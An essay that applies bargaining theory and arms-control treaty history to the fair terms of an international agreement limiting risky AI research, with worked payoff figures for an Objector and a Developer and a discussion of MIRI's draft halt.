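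The most widely used rule for dividing the gains from an agreement comes from John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). It selects the agreement that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains, each measured from the disagreement point. When the parties can pay each other, and a payment benefits the recipient exactly as much as it costs the payer, the rule splits the total gain equally. If the total is *G* and one party gets *g*, the product is *g*(*G* − *g*), which is largest when *g* is half of *G*.

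Inspected research is worth −1.0 to the Objector and 11.5 to the Developer, for a total of 10.5. If the Developer has a right to proceed, the disagreement point is full-speed research, which is worth −46.2 to the Objector and 14.9 to the Developer, for a total of −31.3. Moving to inspected research raises the total by 41.8, and each side should get half of that gain, or 20.9. The Objector should end up with −46.2 + 20.9 = −25.3. Inspected research alone would leave it with −1.0, so it pays the Developer 24.3.

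If nobody may impose the risk without consent, the disagreement point is a halt, and the Developer pays 6.3. If the disagreement point is a war, the Developer pays 11.3. The table shows the same steps for each disagreement point, with figures rounded at the end.

| Without an agreement | Objector; Developer | Total gain from inspected research | Half of the gain | Payment | Final payoffs (Objector; Developer) |
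|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-speed research | −46.2; 14.9 | 41.8 | 20.9 | Objector pays 24.3 | −25.3; 35.8 |
| Halt | 0; 0 | 10.5 | 5.2 | Developer pays 6.3 | 5.2; 5.2 |
| Fighting | −30; −40 | 80.5 | 40.2 | Developer pays 11.3 | 10.2; 0.2 |

The research and the inspections are the same in every row, but the payment varies by more than 35. Two honest parties could therefore make incompatible demands. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes AI agents that lock in such demands and then fall back on whatever they would do without a deal, which may be conflict. The same would happen to an Objector that insisted on receiving 6.3 and a Developer that insisted on receiving 24.3.

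Philosophers have proposed other rules, and none is clearly best, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics*. Under Nash's rule, for example, adding options that are all better for a party can leave that party worse off. When payoffs are transferable, though, the main alternatives also split the gain equally, although one does so only if equal gains count as fair. In this example, the choice of baseline matters far more than the choice of rule.

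### What the calculation assumes

States can't transfer well-being directly to each other. Suppose each unit the Developer gave up was worth only half a unit to the Objector, perhaps because the Developer offered technology that the Objector could not fully use. If bargaining started from a halt, the Developer would then give up 6.8 units under Nash's rule, and the Objector would gain only half as much as the Developer.

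The figures also use each side's own estimate of the risk. If both accepted the Objector's 5%, the Objector would pay only 3.6 if the baseline were full-speed research, and the Developer would pay 4.0 if the baseline were a halt. If both accepted the Developer's 0.5%, the payment would be about 4.0 under either baseline. Agreeing about the risk would remove about three quarters of the difference between these two baselines.

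So most of the 24.3 is due to the Objector's greater fear. The Objector has a reason to hide its fear if it has to pay, and to exaggerate it if it expects to be paid. Nash avoided this problem by assuming that the parties fully knew each other's preferences and were equally skilled at bargaining.

### Whether threats should count

*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended Nash's theory to cases in which each party can choose what to threaten. When payoffs are transferable, each party wants to maximize its own payoff minus the other's if the talks fail. The Objector would finish 10 ahead of the Developer by attacking and 61.1 behind by standing aside. It therefore threatens to attack, which results in the payment of 11.3.

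The threat leaves the Objector 5.0 better off than a halt would, half the difference between the two sides' losses from fighting. If the Objector found a weapon that raised the Developer's loss from 40 to 60, the payment would rise by another 10. A party that expects such a rule has a reason to invest in ways of hurting the other.

Under the theory, the Objector gains even from a threat it would not want to carry out. An Objector that put the risk at 3%, and so was bluffing, would still receive about 10.3. This result makes sense only if something forces the parties to carry out their threats. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, found this requirement much less of a problem when the parties deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts. States deal with each other repeatedly but seldom have a court that can enforce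 their contracts.

In 1955, the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite used bargaining theory to settle a quarrel between two imaginary neighbours. Luke plays the piano and Matthew plays the trumpet, and each can hear the other. Luke prefers silence to both playing at once, while Matthew prefers the noise. Failing to agree therefore hurts Luke more, and Braithwaite gave Matthew 26 evenings of playing for every 17 of Luke's.

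Nash's rule gives Luke a smaller share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics* put it at 1 evening in 14, or about 7%, if both play at once when they can't agree. If neither plays when they can't agree, the same rule gives him about 31%.

Matthew resembles the Developer more than the Objector, because he does well by tolerating something his neighbour can't stand. A Developer that thinks its research is safe can get good terms by carrying on, without threatening anyone. In the example, the Developer receives the largest payment.

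In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (1958) rejected Braithwaite's method because it would let Matthew play whenever he liked if he were a drummer who didn't care whether Luke played. Rawls wrote that giving to each according to his threat is "hardly the principle of fairness." He proposed that people agree on how to judge complaints before they know which complaints they will have. Each would then choose rules he could live with even if an enemy assigned him his place.

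Rawls said that the parties could be nations. A government that didn't know whether it would lead the AI race or trail in it would hardly agree that the leader may impose any risk it likes. It would have no more reason to agree to let the country with the most missiles decide. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) quotes a later passage in which Rawls added that accidental advantages from the past should not affect an agreement on basic political principles. By that standard, the United States can't claim better terms on the grounds that the best chip designers happen to be American.

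But Rawls also assumed that no party was powerful enough to dominate the others. A state that expects superintelligence to put it in charge of everyone may see no reason to accept his procedure. His argument can show such a state that its terms are unfair without giving it a selfish reason to change them.

### Baselines that leave threats out

In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) tried to find a fair baseline for people who care only about their own interests. He argued that nobody should bring to the bargain anything gained by making others worse off. This rules out a threat to attack unless the attack is necessary to protect the attacker.

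It is less clear whether the rule also excludes full-speed research. Without the Developer, the Objector would face no risk, so the research makes it worse off by 46.2 on its own estimate and by 1.0 on the Developer's. Both estimates therefore support using a halt as the baseline. But if the Objector stood to gain slightly more than 5 from successful research, instead of 4, the research would benefit it on the Developer's estimate and still harm it badly on its own estimate. The two parties would then disagree about the baseline because they disagree about the risk.

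Another problem is that the Developer would do the same research if the Objector didn't exist, so it isn't exploiting the Objector. Gauthier's book discusses people who dump waste in a river and kill the fish downstream. He doesn't think they take advantage of the people downstream if the two groups have no other dealings. Once the groups trade or cooperate, those upstream have to account for the damage. The United States and China already trade on a huge scale, so each would have to account for the risks it imposes on the other.

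The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general worry about such theories, which is that if moral rules have to fix the baseline first, it is unclear what the agreement adds. In the example, switching the baseline between full-speed research and a halt changes the payment by more than 30, while the total gain to divide with a halt as the baseline is only 10.5.

A threat can also set a minimum without setting the baseline. Ray and Vohra (2024) study bargaining among several parties, some of whom could leave and form their own group. In their solution, such a group must get at least what it could secure by leaving, but the option to leave doesn't raise its share above that minimum. If the threat to fight worked the same way, it would change nothing in the AI example. With a halt as the baseline, both sides already do far better than in a war. With full-speed research as the baseline,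 the Objector gets −25.3, which is still better than the −30 it would get in a war, so it would go on paying 24.3.

The ROSE value ("random-order surplus extraction"), proposed in 2022, is an attempt to define a division that threats can't change. It averages the results of two imaginary negotiations, one with each side moving first. The first mover commits to an action, knowing that the other side will respond in its own interest, and can pay for a better response. If the Objector moves first, it has to leave the Developer with 14.9, the value of full-speed research. If the Developer moves first, it can secure about 13.7 before the Objector would rather fight. The average is 14.3. Inspected research alone gives the Developer 11.5, so the Objector pays the remaining 2.8.

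Raising the Developer's loss in a war from 40 to 60 would not change that payment. But this version assumes that the Objector can commit only to attacking or not attacking, whereas nearly all threats between states are conditional. If the Objector can commit to attacking unless the Developer halts, the Developer has to pay about 0.5, a change of 3.3. A more destructive war would not change the payment further.

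The ROSE value also takes the danger to the Objector as given, because the Developer would do the research for its own benefit, not to pressure anyone. A division that is hard to influence through extortion can therefore still seem unfair to people who never agreed to the risk.

### Compensation for stopping

Nozick thought that people who forbid a risky activity should sometimes pay those who have to give it up. His example in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* is an epileptic whom others forbid to drive, although he might never have hurt anyone. The ban makes them safer but puts him at a disadvantage, so they should compensate him for that disadvantage, perhaps by helping him pay for taxis.

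By this reasoning, the Objector might owe the Developer something for accepting inspections. It would owe far less than 24.3, because inspections leave the Developer only 3.4 worse off than full-speed research would, whereas full compensation for a halt would be 14.9. Nozick's rule might require less still, because it covers only a person's disadvantage compared with what other people can normally do. Under this rule, a country that loses a medicine its hospitals need has a better claim than investors who lose the chance of a huge profit.

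The rule also doesn't require compensating someone for giving up Russian roulette played on strangers, and an Objector that expects superintelligence to kill everyone will say the research is no better. Nozick also denied that people must pay someone to abandon a project he started only to be paid for stopping. Without that exception, compensation could encourage more research. If five more companies announced similar projects, stopping all six would cost about 89. An agreement could discourage this by covering only projects that existed before a fixed date.

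The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, shows how compensation can work. It gave developing countries ten extra years to phase out the most damaging chemicals, but China and India stayed out until richer countries agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to help them. The fund has since paid out several billion dollars. Rich countries had caused most of the damage, so this was also fairer than asking everyone to pay the same. For AI, many of the people at risk are much poorer than the Developers, and it would be hard to justify charging them for their own safety.

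### Whether a coerced agreement binds

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties has two articles on coercion. Under Article 51, a state's consent has no legal effect if someone obtained it by threatening the state's representative. Article 52 makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter's principles. The standard example is Hitler's treatment of Emil Hácha, the Czechoslovak president, in March 1939. Hácha signed away his country's independence in Berlin after Hermann Göring threatened to bomb Prague.

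The agreement is therefore valid only if the threat was lawful. A treaty signed under threat of force could stand if the Security Council had authorised that force, but if the Objector had threatened an unlawful strike, the treaty would be void even if its terms were fair. The Developer could comply for years and still challenge the treaty, because the Convention's usual rule about acquiescence doesn't apply to treaties obtained by unlawful threats of force. It could therefore wait to object until its research was nearly finished. To prevent this, the Objector would have to withdraw the threat and ask the Developer to agree again.

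Milder pressure doesn't make a treaty void. At the conference that drafted the Convention, 19 states wanted Article 52 to cover economic and political pressure as well. Western governments objected that this would put too many treaties in doubt, and the conference settled for a separate declaration that condemned such pressure. An inspection agreement obtained through chip controls would therefore probably be valid.

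Courts also require proof of coercion. In 1961 Iceland agreed to let the International Court of Justice settle any dispute with Britain over fishing limits. Iceland later complained that the Royal Navy had been protecting British trawlers at the time. In 1973 the Court accepted that force can make a treaty void but refused to act on a vague accusation without evidence.

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert separates the legal effect of an agreement from the obligation it creates. In "Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation" (1993), she argues that a person who agrees under threat has still made an agreement, and so has the obligation that any agreement creates. She doesn't regard this obligation as a moral duty, so there may be good moral reasons for breaking the agreement. On her view, a Developer that agreed under threat could not say that it had never really agreed.

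A treaty with many members also creates obligations to states that threatened nobody. Suppose China forced the United States to sign, and Brazil gave up its own project because it relied on the treaty. Even if the United States owed China nothing, Brazil could reasonably complain if the United States secretly resumed its research.

### Compromises that must never be made

The philosopher Avishai Margalit thinks people should usually be willing to give up some justice for peace. In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010), he makes an exception for agreements that establish or maintain an inhuman regime, meaning one that systematically practises cruelty and humiliation. He thinks people should never make those agreements, whatever the consequences. One of his examples is the promise Britain and the United States made at Yalta in 1945 to return Soviet citizens to Stalin, many of them against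 their will. Some faced execution and many others went to labour camps.

An agreement on AI need not be like that, since inspectors can count chips without helping anyone oppress a population. But a clause requiring countries to send back researchers who had fled abroad could repeat what happened after Yalta, and monitoring researchers could help a government find dissidents. Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed halt creates some paths to authoritarian rule, although they think the present race creates more.

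Margalit's rule becomes hard to accept if the only alternative is extinction. People can overthrow or outlive a cruel regime, but they can't recover from extinction. But a government could use the same argument to excuse almost any treatment of its own citizens. An Objector would therefore need very strong evidence that no decent agreement could prevent extinction before making an exception to the rule.

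### Terms that both sides could defend

An agreement is easier to defend as fair if the Objector accepts the limits it demands of others. Equal limits can still affect the parties unequally, because the party that is ahead gives up its lead and the others give up the chance to catch up. Sharing the benefits of the research can reduce that difference. For example, if inspected research produces a new medicine, the countries that stopped or slowed their own projects should be able to buy it on reasonable terms.

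Third countries need a say because two states can strike a bargain that harms everyone else. Suppose again that the rest of the world would lose 5,000 in a catastrophe and gains nothing from the research. Compared with a halt, inspected research gives the Objector and the Developer a combined gain of 10.5. Everyone else's expected loss is 25 on the Objector's estimate of the risk, or 2.5 on the Developer's. The two parties could therefore compensate everyone else and still gain on the Developer's estimate, but not on the Objector's. If the Objector believes its own estimate, it can't sign for its own benefit and also claim to be protecting the world.

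Each party must also be able to check that the others comply, without exposing secrets that would help an attacker. Because the parties disagree about the risk, the agreement should state what evidence would change the limits, who would decide, and how a member could leave. A Developer that thinks the danger is small will accept a temporary limit more readily than a permanent one.

These terms concern the content of an agreement, not how the parties reached it. A Developer might sign a fair agreement because of an unlawful threat, or freely sign an unfair one because it is poor and has few alternatives.

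### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 sets unequal limits by design. It recognises five states as nuclear powers, because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and forbids every other member from acquiring nuclear weapons. The other members must accept international inspections of their civilian nuclear programmes, while the five choose which of their civilian sites to open to inspectors.

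In return, the nuclear powers promised to help others use nuclear energy peacefully and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the treaty, but other states at the talks in Geneva secured the article on disarmament and a conference to review progress. But they could not make the nuclear powers disarm. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, and all five nuclear powers in the treaty still have nuclear weapons.

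India never joined, and in 1998 Jaswant Singh, who soon became its foreign minister, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". Each of the five can also veto any amendment to the treaty. The other members had their best chance to bargain in 1995, when the treaty came up for extension. They agreed to extend it indefinitely, partly in return for promises of a complete ban on nuclear tests and of efforts towards a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. States signed the test ban in 1996, but it has never entered into force.

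Even so, about 190 states belong to the treaty, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. One reason is that a country without nuclear weapons gains a great deal if its neighbours don't build them either. Most members are probably better off than if every country were allowed to build the bomb, though they accepted a poor bargain compared with a world in which no country was allowed to threaten others with it.

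An AI treaty that let the leading countries continue their research and stopped everyone else would be harder to defend than a similar treaty on nuclear weapons. A state without nuclear weapons can hope that the nuclear powers will deter one another. But if a superintelligence built in California escaped control, the countries that had given up their own research would be no safer for having done so.

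### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year and the Americans asked for seven. According to Daley, each number was a political judgement about how much doubt the government could accept, and no technical expert had worked out either one.

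Suppose, for illustration, that 50 tremors a year were suspicious, five of them were secret tests, and inspectors picked sites at random. Inspectors would have a 28% chance of finding at least one test with three visits, and a 55% chance with seven. Three visits would deter cheating only if the penalty for getting caught were at least about 2.6 times the gain from getting away with it. With seven visits, a penalty of about 0.8 times the gain would be enough. So three visits might have been enough if Moscow would have suffered badly from being caught, but too few if Washington would have done nothing.

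The Americans feared secret tests, and the Soviet government feared that inspectors would spy, so splitting the difference at five would have looked fair without necessarily being fair. Khrushchev told the American editor Norman Cousins that he had persuaded his ministers to accept three visits because he believed the Americans would settle for that, and that he felt foolish when they asked for more. Another concession would have humiliated him, whatever its technical value.

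The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect without entering the other's territory. It left out underground tests, and the two countries carried out more than a thousand over the following decades. But its limits applied equally to both, and people everywhere benefited from less radioactive fallout.

Daley thinks AI inspections would raise the same difficulty in a worse form. Records of how a data centre used its chips could reveal a forbidden training run, but they might also expose commercial or military secrets. Better tools for analysing the records would reveal more cheating but also more secrets. Chips that use cryptography to prove how much computing they have done, without showing what it was for, could help. But if the parties protect their secrets more carefully, some doubt remains, which domestic opponents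 of the agreement can use to demand more inspections.

He suggests that the United States and China might begin by declaring their largest training runs in advance and letting each other monitor them, before agreeing to any limit. This would reduce the chance of a surprise without either country having to stop. But a state that expected a small lead to become permanent dominance would still have little reason to take part, since advance warning would help its rival.

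### MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft does well on equal limits, since it would stop large training runs in the United States, China and everywhere else. But the two countries would give up different things. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would lose its lead, which they estimate at about six months, and that the halt would impose costs on industry and financial markets. An American negotiator could ask China for something in return. By Rawls's standard, an accidental lead gives the United States no claim to better terms, but China might still find it worthwhile to concede something to get an agreement.

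The benefits are mostly safety and continued use of existing models, along with access to chips for countries that join. Scher and colleagues accept that the world would go without some useful AI. Under a rule like Nozick's, the poor country from the earlier example, which wanted a model to find treatments for a deadly disease, could ask for help with its medical research. Rich members could fund trials and give its scientists time on monitored chips without allowing a larger training run.

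To verify compliance, inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later replace some visits and allow more uses of the hardware. They warn that inspections could expose sensitive information, which also worried Khrushchev.

Third countries would have the least reason to call the arrangement fair, because the Executive Council could change their obligations without their consent. To give them a say without slowing the Council in an emergency, the draft could make the Council's changes expire after, for example, six months unless most members approved them. A similar rule could protect members from a sudden loosening of the limits, which might endanger them more than a tightening would.

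The terms for ending the halt matter most to a Developer that thinks the risk is small. Either founder could block a change to the limits, so if they never agreed on what counts as safe, a temporary halt would become permanent. They could reduce that danger by choosing the tests and the reviewers before the halt began, when neither knew what the evidence would show. They could also promise a full review after a fixed period, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did, and keep the limits in force until the review was complete.
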